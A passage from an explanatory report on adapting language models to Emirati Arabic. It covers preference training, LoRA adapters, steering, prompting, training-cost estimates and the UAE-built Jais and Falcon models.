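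Suppose the better answer is *titghayyar shway* and the worse one is its MSA equivalent. The two share the first word in writing, so it cancels out and only the second word affects the loss. Suppose also that the frozen copy gives *shway* a probability of 0.6 and *qalīlan* 0.3. The model starts out identical to the copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves the model's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.29 + 1.10 = 1.39. With β at 0.5, the value that worked best for Nile-Chat, the loss drops to 0.41.

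Developers can produce such pairs easily. *DiaLLM* (2026), a paper on English dialects, used a program to rewrite standard sentences in dialect, then treated the dialect version as better and the original as worse. Emirati and MSA versions of the same conversation would work just as well. But these pairs would only teach a model to avoid MSA. To keep it from drifting into Saudi or Kuwaiti dialect, developers would also need pairs in which the answer marked as worse is a good Saudi or Kuwaiti one.

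Another method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) compares it with DPO. KTO might suit this job because an Emirati can tell at once that a sentence sounds wrong without having to write a better one.

### Testing the result

Developers usually check progress with an automatic score. A common one for Arabic is ADI2, which Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AL-QASIDA*. One program estimates how far a text is from MSA, another estimates the probability that it comes from the requested country, and ADI2 multiplies the two estimates. A text that scores 0.9 for dialect and 0.5 for Saudi Arabia gets 0.45.

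A model can score well on ADI2, a measure of dialect, and still give useless answers. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (Alali and Issam, 2026) describes an entry in a competition for models that write Arabic dialects. For each request, the system generated 20 answers and kept the one with the highest ADI2 score, which the competition also used to measure dialect. It beat every other entry on that measure for Saudi and Syrian. But human raters gave its Saudi answers only 1.1 for adequacy, compared with 2.4 for fluency. Its translations from Saudi into English scored 0.03, while those from Moroccan and Syrian scored about 50 on the same scale.

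An earlier trial in the same project had the same problem. After tuning, a small Llama model scored 0.78 on ADI2 for Syrian, compared with 0.33 for Jais-2-8B. But its translations matched the reference texts far less closely, scoring 0.14 against 0.43 for Jais, so Alali and Issam chose Jais.

Native speakers are a better check if they don't know which model wrote each answer. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy et al., 2026), two raters per dialect scored 7,200 answers blind for fluency, coherence, authenticity and formality. In one case, the raters found that a change had made a model's Moroccan more authentic but less fluent and coherent, while the automatic judge registered only an improvement. In *Beyond Fluency*, Saudi experts wrote down in advance what a good answer had to contain and applied the same list to every model. Automatic identification fails for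 Emirati, so only this kind of test is convincing.

### Training a small add-on instead of the whole model

Supervised and preference training can adjust every weight in the model, or developers can keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation.

A model's layers consist mostly of matrices, which are tables of weights that turn one long list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

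new matrix = W + BA

If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million weights. At rank 16, A is 16 by 8,192 and B is 8,192 by 16. Together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as W, and training changes only these. A condenses the 8,192 incoming numbers into 16, and B turns those 16 into corrections to the 8,192 outgoing ones. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

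The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. Barmandah used rank 32 for the Saudi dialects. Shang and colleagues used rank 256 for Nile-Chat, and at that rank the same matrix would need about 4.2 million new numbers. Nile-Chat had first gone through continued pretraining on 1.15 billion words of Egyptian text. Adapters don't always match full training. When the Nile-Chat team tried both for the preference round, training all the weights gave better results in benchmarks and with human testers.

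Developers can also train adapters separately and then merge them. Alali and Issam trained one adapter on 10,000 Moroccan sentences and another on 10,000 pairs of English and Moroccan sentences. The first raised Jais-2-8B's ADI2 score for Moroccan from 0.18 to 0.44 but hardly improved its translation. The second improved translation considerably but raised ADI2 only to 0.26. Merging the two gave the best translation score and an ADI2 of 0.38.

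The method also works on very large models. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) describes adding a LoRA adapter for Arabic to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights.

### What "new layers" could mean

According to Albergotti, OpenAI adds "new layers" in post-training, which could be adapters. LoRA adds matrices alongside the existing ones, while an older adapter design inserts small new layers between the existing layers, which would fit the description literally. Adapters would also suit a company with many local markets, since one base model could serve them all with a different adapter for each.

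But the phrase fits ordinary post-training just as well. In that case, the "layers" are rounds of training after pretraining, and they change only the values of the model's weights. The phrase could also be a journalist's loose summary of several techniques, perhaps including written instructions or filters, although the mention of post-training makes it less likely that these were the only methods used.

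No public source shows which reading is correct. The article gives no separate source for its sentence about layers. The phrase "subtle tweaks", used for OpenAI's work on dialects, comes from one unnamed person and would fit any of these readings. A user couldn't find out by talking to the chatbot either. After training, developers can permanently add BA into W, which leaves a model of exactly the same size and shape as before.

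Outside research can at least test the same source's claim that the tweaks draw on language samples from pretraining.

### Is the dialect already in the model?

In late 2024, Robinson and colleagues compared models from the Canadian company Cohere before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models were better at replying in the user's dialect but much worse at following requests. Part of their advantage in dialect came from repeating the user's words. Still, the result suggests that post-training, with its mostly formal example answers, had taught the models to avoid a dialect they could write. ChatGPT also tended to avoid dialect at the time. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation in Egyptian Arabic before it answered in Egyptian.

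The experiment by Elozeiri and colleagues is more direct, because it draws out the dialect without any training. They took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in MSA and one in a dialect, and recorded the list of numbers each produced at one layer of the model. The average difference between the lists gives a direction, v, from MSA towards the dialect. They then added a multiple of v to the model's numbers at that layer while it wrote the first 30 tokens of its answer.

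This worked well with ALLaM, the Saudi model. Native speakers' formality rating for its answers to Saudi prompts fell from 4.4 to 3.0 out of 5 after the change, while their average quality rating rose from 3.5 to 4.1. The weights had not changed, so the Saudi words must have come from ALLaM's earlier training. The result may also help explain why small adapters can be enough. If adding a single direction moves a model from MSA into dialect, a correction of rank 16 or 32 has enough capacity to do the same.

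Fanar, a model from Qatar, responded differently. Its Egyptian Arabic became much less formal, but its Saudi Arabic barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.6. Its training data may have included too little Saudi Arabic, or the researchers may have had too few sentences to find the right direction, since the weakest results came from the dialects with the fewest sentences. Nobody has published a similar experiment for Emirati Arabic or for an OpenAI model.

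### Why tuning worked for some dialects and not others

If dialects are already in the model, a modest number of examples should be enough to make it use them. Al Kautsar and colleagues tested this on three small models, using their own conversations for the supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of lines that GlotLID classified as the requested variety.

| Model | Dialect, before | Dialect, after | MSA, before | MSA, after |
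|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 12.7 | 78.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 7.7 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.4 | 17.0 | 78.0 | 76.9 |

Llama's score doubled but was still low, Gemma's barely changed, and all three models became somewhat worse at keeping to MSA when prompted to use it. Because of GlotLID's labelling fault, the averages contain no information about Emirati.

Gemma's average combines large gains and losses. Its Moroccan score rose from 18 to 56 per cent, while its Egyptian score fell from 68 to 51. The nearest thing to an Emirati result in the experiment is Gemma's score for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Yemen, which fell from 27 to 20 per cent on the looser count that accepts any dialect from the right region.

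The Moroccan result supports the idea that fine-tuning brings out what a model already knows. The Moroccan conversations contain about 14,000 words, far too few to teach a dialect from nothing, so Gemma's earlier training probably included a good deal of Moroccan. But the result could also overstate how well Gemma learned the dialect. Moroccan has many words that no other dialect uses, and a model can get GlotLID to classify a sentence as Moroccan by including a few of them. Gulf dialects have fewer such words. After tuning, one of Gemma's lines for the UAE included *ʿashān* ("so that") and *nshūf* ("we see"), which are colloquial but just as natural in Cairo.

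Other teams got better results with a single country's speech.

| Study | Starting model | Dialect data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kautsar and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Part or all of 3,471 conversations in 13 dialects | Right dialect: 16.4% to 17.0% |
| Barmandah | ALLaM-7B | 5,466 pairs in two Saudi dialects, a tenth of them kept for testing | Any Gulf dialect: 48.0% to 84.2% |
| Alali and Issam | Jais-2-8B | 10,000 Moroccan sentences | ADI2: 0.18 to 0.44 |
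| Shang and colleagues | Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) | 1.15 billion words and 1.85 million examples, mostly Egyptian | Ahead of Llama, Jais and ALLaM on Egyptian tests |

Part of the difference comes from how the answers were scored. Barmandah counted an answer as Saudi if a program classified it as Gulf Arabic, so a perfect Kuwaiti answer would have passed. The program was lenient in other ways too, accepting 68 per cent of the answers from AceGPT, an untuned Arabic model whose dialect native Saudis rated only about 1.4 out of 5. They rated the tuned ALLaM 3.4, so its improvement over other models was real, but they did not rate ALLaM before tuning.

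Differences in training data also explain a good deal. Barmandah's model had thousands of examples for two neighbouring dialects, while the models in ArabCulture-Dialogue had a few hundred conversations for each country and apparently had to learn all 13 dialects at once. Examples from Cairo and Beirut may well have interfered with those from Abu Dhabi. Barmandah's model learned to write Saudi dialect, but training on synthetic data also made its answers much more alike. Their similarity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.66 after tuning.

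Most of these models have between 7 and 9 billion weights, so size explains almost nothing here. The text used in pretraining matters more. In ArabCulture-Dialogue, ALLaM, a Saudi model, wrote the right dialect for Saudi Arabia 58 per cent of the time even without tuning, compared with 22 per cent for Gemma. Barmandah's fine-tuning therefore strengthened a tendency that ALLaM already had. Nile-Chat started from a general model and used a much more intensive method, with continued pretraining before any fine-tuning. Its collection of Egyptian text is nearly 900 times as large as the roughly 1.3 million words that all the public recordings of Emirati would yield.

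OpenAI starts from a better model than any of these studies did. GPT-5 wrote recognisable Gulf Arabic without special tuning, and a few thousand good Emirati examples would probably have more effect on a model like that than on Gemma. This is an inference, since none of the studies tuned a model of GPT-5's class for a dialect.

### Could an instruction do the same job?

Developers can also specify the dialect in the prompt, without training the model. Elozeiri and colleagues tested this as a baseline. The instruction raised ALLaM's ADI2 score from 0.31 to 0.63 for Egyptian, from 0.17 to 0.52 for Moroccan and from 0.04 to 0.19 for Saudi. The Moroccan gain is larger than the one Alali and Issam got by training Jais-2-8B on 10,000 sentences. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but both teams used the same score and the same family of tests.

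Examples in the prompt also help. Robinson and colleagues gave Cohere's Command-R+ five sample requests with answers in the right dialect, and its scores rose for every dialect and type of text they tried. A native speaker can write the examples in an afternoon, and the model needs no training, but it has to process the extra text with every request.

An instruction helps less when the model knows little of the dialect. It raised Fanar's score for Saudi dialect only from 0.004 to 0.028. Tuning and instructions also work together. Barmandah trained one version of ALLaM with a tag naming the dialect in front of each request, and another without the tag. The tagged version produced Gulf Arabic 84 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the untagged one.

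In ArabCulture-Dialogue, GPT-5's instructions already named the dialect, yet GlotLID did not classify about four in ten of its lines for the Gulf region as Gulf Arabic. Even allowing for GlotLID's mistakes, naming the dialect again won't do much to fix lines that sound Saudi instead of Emirati. Preference training that compares Emirati answers with Saudi ones is better suited to that problem, and it requires Emiratis to judge the pairs.

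## How much cheaper is fine-tuning than retraining?

Fine-tuning a large model for a dialect can take about 100,000 times less computation than training one from scratch. The saving in money is much smaller, because most of the cost of a dialect version comes from native speakers' work and from running the model, both of which a retrained model would also need. OpenAI and G42 have not published a price or budget for the UAE version.

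### What Semafor reported about cost

Albergotti wrote in Semafor that retraining "would be cost-prohibitive", referring to OpenAI's general practice in local markets. Three days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) contrasted the project with building a model from scratch, which it called extremely costly. Neither article gave a figure.

"Retrain" is also ambiguous. It could mean repeating pretraining from the beginning or continuing it with more Arabic text. Albergotti probably meant starting again, because continued pretraining costs far less and would hardly be prohibitive for a company of OpenAI's size.

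### How much computation each kind of training takes

Researchers estimate the computation with a simple rule, which *ATLAS* (2025), a study of training models in many languages, also uses:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, the model multiplies each of these weights by an incoming number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Calculating how to change the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

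OpenAI does not disclose N or D for its current models, so the figures in the table are illustrative. They assume a model that uses 200 billion weights per token. (Many large models have more weights than this in total but use only some of them at a time.) For fine-tuning, they assume 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, which the model goes through three times. The prices assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2.50 an hour.

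| Kind of training | Tokens | Operations | Compared with pretraining | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | – | $42 million |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 200 times less | $210,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | 1.8 × 10^20 | about 130,000 times less | $310 |

The ratios depend only on the number of tokens, because model size cancels out. So they would hold for whichever model OpenAI is tuning, as long as the amounts of text are similar. Training only an adapter would cut the $310 by up to a third, because the program doesn't have to calculate changes to the fixed weights.

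### Would retraining really be prohibitive?

The pretraining figure in the table is plausible for a leading model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The total includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post pointed out that the company's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

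OpenAI's models may need more computation to train than Anthropic's. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But he can't see the competitors' figures, because AI companies usually keep them secret.

At the prices assumed in the table, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million, which a leading AI company could afford. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the run would cost less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending.

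The rental price of one successful run does not cover the researchers, the smaller experiments that come first or the runs that fail. After pretraining, a model also needs reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful assistant. This stage can make a large difference. Radar Digital reported that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Retraining a model for Emirati Arabic would mean repeating all this work, whereas fine-tuning starts with a model for which it is already done.

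"Prohibitive" best describes retraining a model for every market. At $42 million each, separate models for 20 countries would cost $840 million in chip rental, and OpenAI would have to spend that again for the next generation. The chips would also be unavailable for other work. Retraining for a single wealthy customer might be affordable, but there would be little reason to do it. So little Emirati text is available that a model retrained for the UAE would learn from almost the same text as the old one.

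### The cost of examples

The $310 for fine-tuning covers only the chips. At the $2.88 per conversation that Al Kautsar and colleagues paid, having people write 100,000 examples would cost about $290,000, nearly a thousand times as much as the computation.

Even this figure is probably too low for Emirati. The conversations average only 48 words in dialect, while an answer about renewing a trade licence could easily run to several hundred. The team also started from an existing set of cultural questions. Its total of about $10,000 probably excludes the salaries of the paper's 16 authors, since it appears in a note about the annotators' pay. But the price also covers a formal version of each conversation, which a team training a chatbot might not need.

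Pretraining looks cheaper than it is because developers get most of the text without paying its writers. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much. Developers lose this saving when a dialect has little written text, because someone has to pay people to produce more.

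Using model-generated examples is the obvious way to save money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They estimated that a pair of answers ranked by a person costs $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and that a pair written and ranked by models costs one or two cents. They then trained three small models on each kind of data and had another model judge the results.

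The first few hundred dollars of generated data produced most of the improvement. For general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000 (10,000 pairs), where it beat the generated data for two of the three models. For summaries, it never matched the generated data. Small amounts of human data could also make a model worse. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41 per cent of the time before training, but only 20 per cent after training on 230 human-ranked examples. The model needed about 6,000 examples, at a cost of $7,800, to return to its starting level.

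These results probably overstate how well generated data would work for Emirati. The study did not test dialects, and its data came from models that were fluent in the language they were writing. If generated answers contained Saudi or Kuwaiti phrases, a model trained on them would learn those phrases. A sensible compromise is to generate pairs of answers and pay Emiratis to choose between them. At $1.30 a pair, 10,000 pairs would cost $13,000, though qualified Emiratis would probably charge more than crowdworkers.

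### Testing, running and repeating

Testing requires native speakers too. Elozeiri and colleagues used 7,200 answers, and rating that many once each would cost about $9,400 at $1.30 an answer. People who know Emirati law would need to test any content restrictions separately.

Running a separate version can cost more than making it. If the model has 2 trillion weights and each takes up one byte of memory, it would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2.50 per chip per hour, reserving them for a year would cost about $550,000, even if nobody used the chatbot. An adapter reduces this cost because many versions can share one copy of the original weights. But the saving would be small if the UAE wanted its own copy in an Abu Dhabi data centre anyway.

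Answering questions also takes computation, about two operations per active weight for each token. With 200 billion active weights, an exchange of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14 operations, so 450,000 exchanges use as much computation as the whole fine-tuning run. The ordinary ChatGPT would use the same amount to answer the same questions, so the Emirati version adds no extra computation at this stage.

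The fine-tuned version costs about $860,000 in total, including the examples, the ranked pairs, the testing, the chips for training and a year of reserved chips. A retrained version would need all of these plus $42 million for pretraining, making it about 50 times as expensive. The exact ratio depends heavily on the assumptions, but the gap in total cost is certainly much narrower than the gap in computation.

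Fine-tuning also has to be repeated for each new model. An adapter corrects the weights it was trained with, so it won't work on a model with different ones. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so a version tuned in February would already be based on an old model. The training examples can be reused, which makes the second round cheaper, but the new version has to be tested from scratch.

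A fine-tuned model can be short-lived. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform for developers in stages, according to a note of 8 May 2026 on its *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). New customers can no longer use the platform, and existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

This doesn't necessarily affect the UAE project, which OpenAI's staff are working on directly. In 2024 OpenAI described a similar service, in which its engineers help a customer set up data, training and tests, and gave the example of tuning GPT-4 for the South Korean operator SK Telecom.

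### When would continued pretraining be worth it?

Continued pretraining on 100 billion tokens would cost about $210,000, a relatively small addition to the cost of a national chatbot. The difficulty is finding enough Emirati text. All the public recordings of Emirati contain roughly 1.3 million words, or about 2.6 million tokens if an Arabic word takes two tokens on average. Training on those would cost around $5. To reach 100 billion tokens, OpenAI would have to use mostly MSA and other dialects.

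*ATLAS* gives a rough guide to when training from scratch would be better. For models with 2 billion weights, it compared training from scratch in one language with further training of a multilingual model. Further training was better up to a crossover point of between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and training from scratch was better beyond that. *ATLAS* also estimated that the computation needed to reach the crossover point grows with N^1.65, where N is the number of weights. Since computation is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens, the number of tokens grows with N^0.65. For a model 100 times as large, the crossover point would be about 20 times as high, or roughly 3 to 6 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the largest models tested, which had 8 billion weights, but the amount of Emirati text falls short of it by a factor of around a million.

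Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tested whether continued pretraining on a small amount of dialect text helps, using Québec French. They trained nine models on 30 million tokens each, then tested them on matching regional expressions with their meanings. The benefit depended on how well a model already handled the dialect. CroissantLLM gained the most, improving from 27.5 to 35.7 per cent after training on formal writing from Québec.

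The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Doubling a mixed collection to 60 million tokens raised CroissantLLM's score by only 0.1 points, while removing the literary works from the full collection lowered it from 33.7 to 28.3. Training only on informal text, mostly web forums, made eight of the nine models worse at the regional expressions. Training on formal text also lowered CroissantLLM's reading comprehension score from 56.2 to 37.7 per cent, although that test had only 178 questions.

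This is discouraging for Emirati, because formal writing in the UAE is in MSA. Dialect poetry and television scripts might be the nearest equivalent to Québec's novels, but both are scarce. However, Khan and colleagues tested only understanding, and strong models already understand Arabic dialects well. Informal text might still help a model write more naturally.

Continued pretraining would make more sense for teaching a model about the UAE than for teaching it the dialect. Many laws, official guidance documents and local histories are written in MSA, and small models did much worse on questions about Emirati customs than on other questions. Inception42 used a similar method for Seraj. For rules that change often, such as visa fees, it would be cheaper to give the chatbot the current document along with the question.

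OpenAI could also add Emirati text to the pretraining data for its next general model. It trains new models anyway, so a few million more tokens would require very little extra computation, and every later version for the Gulf could start from a slightly better base.

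## How do the Arabic models built in the UAE compare?

The UAE already has its own model for Emirati Arabic. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the government research centre behind the Alyah test, announced Falcon-Emirati in October 2026, eight months after Semafor's story about OpenAI and G42. Falcon-Emirati is small and cheap to run, and an Emirati institution holds its weights. OpenAI's models are probably far better at difficult questions. No public test compares the OpenAI version with the local models, so nobody outside the project can say which is better at Emirati Arabic.

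Abu Dhabi has two families of Arabic models. TII makes Falcon. Inception, the G42 company now called Inception42, makes Jais with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In the table, B stands for billions of weights.

| Model | Size | Method | Training text | Tokenizer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 1 (2023) | Up to 30B | From scratch | Arabic (mainly MSA), English, code | Its own | Open weights |
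| Jais-adapted (2024) | Several, including 7B and 13B | Continued pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 | Arabic and English | Llama's, with Arabic tokens added | Open weights |
| Jais 2 (by January 2026) | 8B, 70B | From scratch | More dialect and Arab culture | Its own | Open weights |
| Jais 3 (October 2026) | Six, 0.9B to 375B | Continued pretraining of K2 Horizon | Natural, translated and synthetic Arabic, plus English | Unchanged | Open weights; K2 Horizon has an Apache 2.0 licence |
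| Falcon Arabic (May 2025) | 7B | Continued pretraining of Falcon 3 | 600 billion tokens; the Arabic is all native | 32,000 Arabic tokens added | No download at launch |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic (January 2026) | 3B, 7B, 34B | Almost certainly continued pretraining of Falcon-H1 | About 300 billion tokens, roughly a third Arabic | No change announced | Free online; Falcon-H1 has TII's own licence |
| Falcon-Emirati (October 2026) | 7B | Further training of Falcon-H1 Arabic | Emirati content, MSA texts on Emirati culture, synthetic data | No change announced | Online through Falcon Chat |

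### Jais

G42 developed the first Jais with MBZUAI and Cerebras, an American AI chip maker, according to Microsoft (2024), which was bringing the model to its Azure cloud. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on the newest generation, states that the Arabic in the first model's training text was mainly MSA. For fine-tuning, the developers created a set of questions and answers about the UAE and its neighbours, listed as NativeQA in *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. So the developers deliberately added knowledge of the Emirates from the start, but gave the dialect much less attention.

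In 2024 the Jais team tried a cheaper method and adapted Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces called tokens, was an obstacle. One designed for English breaks Arabic words into many tokens, and a model has to process or write each one separately. If, to use invented figures, the original tokenizer needed five tokens for a typical Arabic word and an improved one needed two, the same answer would take 60 per cent less work to write, and a conversation could be two and a half times as long before it reached the model's length limit.

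The team therefore added Arabic tokens to Llama's vocabulary. A new token starts without useful weights because the model has not been trained on it. So the team first fitted the new tokens to the existing model, then trained the whole model on Arabic and English text together.

For Jais 2, the developers went back to training from scratch. They built two models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and put more emphasis on dialects, poetry, cooking and questions about Islam. Even so, the smaller model wrote in the requested dialect less than half as often as GPT-5 in tests by Al Kautsar and colleagues.

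Jais 3 is again an adaptation, this time of a model from Abu Dhabi. All six versions start from K2 Horizon, a general-purpose family that MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released in September 2026, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). Most K2 Horizon models were trained on about 22 trillion tokens. About 7 per cent of that was text in 17 languages other than English, among which Arabic had the second-largest share. About a quarter of the text used to design the tokenizer was Arabic, so the Jais team could use the tokenizer unchanged.

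The team then trained every weight in each model, not just an adapter, but soon ran short of Arabic. Natural text from the web and literature made up only about 19 per cent of the mixture. Another 38 per cent was translated, transliterated or synthetic Arabic, including a good deal of Arabizi, Arabic typed in Latin letters as many people do in text messages. About two-thirds of the Arabic in this stage therefore came from software rather than from people writing Arabic.

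The dialect material has the same limitation. Its parallel texts are English conversations that a language model translated. This produces plenty of dialect text quickly, but the text can only be as authentic as the Emirati or Moroccan that the model produces. *Jais 3* also describes its coverage by region, such as Gulf, Egyptian and Levantine, and the Gulf includes several countries besides the UAE.

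Further training can erase some of what a model learned earlier. To limit this, the developers mixed in some of K2 Horizon's own training material throughout. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers, followed by preference training and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Writing a sentence with all its vowel marks would be such a task.

The models averaged 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the K2 Horizon models they were built from. Bayoumi (2026) reported in *«جيس 3».. ذكاء اصطناعي إماراتي يفهم اللهجات والسياق الثقافي* that one model's score on one test rose from 56.4 to 79.6. MBZUAI and Inception42 ran these tests themselves, using 24 benchmarks, so the results need outside confirmation. But the Jais team did use three language models to check 15 sets of questions, and removed the 5.3 per cent that all three flagged as faulty. The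 team also found an item in a widely used Arabic test that gave the number of NATO members as 15, when it is now 32.

K2 Horizon already handled Arabic reasonably well, and more training still helped a lot. A recent GPT model probably starts from a higher level than K2 Horizon and has less to gain in formal Arabic. It has more room to improve in dialect, where GPT-5 was much weaker.

### Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1 Arabic

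The first Arabic model in TII's Falcon series was adapted from Falcon 3, an earlier general model, and has 7 billion weights. At its launch, the institute said the model "captures the full linguistic diversity of the Arab world" (Combs, 2025, *Falcon Arabic*). The developers added 32,000 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary, according to *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*, and TII's *Falcon Arabic* gives the total training text as 600 billion tokens.

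For Falcon Arabic's Arabic data, the developers used only text that people originally wrote in Arabic, because they wanted the model to reflect the language and its culture better (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*). The Jais team used translated text as well to get more data. *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models* presents translation as a necessary evil. It can bring in Western cultural biases, but Arabic models with billions of weights would have been impossible without it. Falcon Arabic suggests that developers can avoid translated text if they start from a finished model, because it has already learned most of what it needs from other languages.

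Boussaha and colleagues also recommend that start-ups, university laboratories and organisations with limited budgets extend an existing model. Institutions in the UAE have repeatedly chosen this method although the country has plenty of money. The shortage of Arabic text is a good reason to use it at any budget.

Users could not download Falcon Arabic when it came out, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. At about the same time, however, TII released the weights of Falcon-H1, a new general model family that supports 18 languages, including Arabic. TII's *Falcon H1 7B Base* lists it under the institute's own licence.

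The Arabic version followed in January 2026. TII almost certainly made it by continuing to pretrain Falcon-H1. Its developers, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2026), write in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* that their training "preserved the multilingual capabilities of Falcon-H1", which makes sense only if they began with Falcon-H1's weights. They used about 300 billion tokens, in nearly equal parts Arabic, English and other material. K2 Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, which is about the size of the largest Falcon-H1 Arabic, was trained on 73 times as many. Press coverage nevertheless gave the impression that TII had made the Arabic model from scratch. Khaleej Times' *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* called it a model built for Arabic speakers "rather than adapted from English".

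Most language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Falcon-H1 combines attention with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and needs only twice the computation for twice the text. The 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions can take in 256,000 tokens at once, or about 200,000 words. This is useful for reading long documents such as contracts, but makes little difference to short questions, such as one about a parking fine.

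TII's own scores for the three sizes show that a larger model isn't necessarily better at dialect. The figures are approximate percentages, except the 71.7.

| Falcon-H1 Arabic | Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard (general Arabic) | ArabCulture (Arab customs) | AraDiCE (dialect and culture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 62 | 62 | 50 |
| 7B | 71.7 | 80 | Mid-50s |
| 34B | 75 | 80 | 53 |

Going from 7 to 34 billion weights raised the general Arabic score by about three points, but the AraDiCE score fell slightly. That may be because the developers used the same dialect text for every size, and a larger model can't learn expressions that aren't in the text. The institute said that the largest model beat Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, rivals with more than 70 billion weights that were over a year old by then. Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* attributed this result to TII's own evaluation.

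### Falcon-Emirati

*Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the Emirati dialect model on TII's page on 6 October, and WAM, the state news agency, announced it the next day. The model has 7 billion parameters and is based on Falcon-H1 Arabic. WAM said the model is meant to understand the dialect's vocabulary, idioms and cultural context, and that users can talk to it in Emirati.

The developers combined authentic Emirati content, MSA texts about the country's culture and heritage, and synthetic data based on language resources designed for the dialect. Authentic Emirati text is the best guide to how people talk, but there isn't much of it. MSA texts can teach the model about Emirati customs, such as weddings, but not how Emiratis would describe them in dialect. Synthetic data can supply any number of sentences, and basing it on dialect resources should help keep out Saudi and Kuwaiti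 phrases. WAM did not give the amounts or say how much of the training was continued pretraining and how much was fine-tuning on example answers.

OpenAI would need similar material for its own version. Its model can probably generate better synthetic text, but TII employs Emirati researchers and has already collected material from native speakers for Alyah.

According to WAM, Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 per cent on *Alyah*, the highest of any open model in the comparison. The table gives some of the scores TII published for the same test in January. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

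| Model | Score on Alyah (%) |
|---|---|
| Falcon-Emirati, 7B (October) | 84.83 |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic, 7B | 82.18 |
| ALLaM, 7B | 77.24 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 74.68 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 74.60 |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic, 3B | 74.51 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 69.74 |
| Falcon-H1, 7B | 65.13 |

The Emirati training added much less than the general Arabic training. Falcon-H1 Arabic answered 964 of the 1,173 questions correctly, 200 more than the original Falcon-H1, and Falcon-Emirati answered 995, a further gain of 31. On this evidence, most of a model's understanding of Emirati comes from learning Arabic well, and specialising in the dialect adds a smaller gain. That gain may be the hardest to make, because the general training has already dealt with the easier questions, and it still reduces the number of errors by about 15 per cent.

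A difference of 31 questions is also small enough for flaws in the test to matter. If Alyah's questions were faulty at the rate the Jais team found in other Arabic tests, about 62 would be unreliable. TII may also have changed the scoring between January and October.

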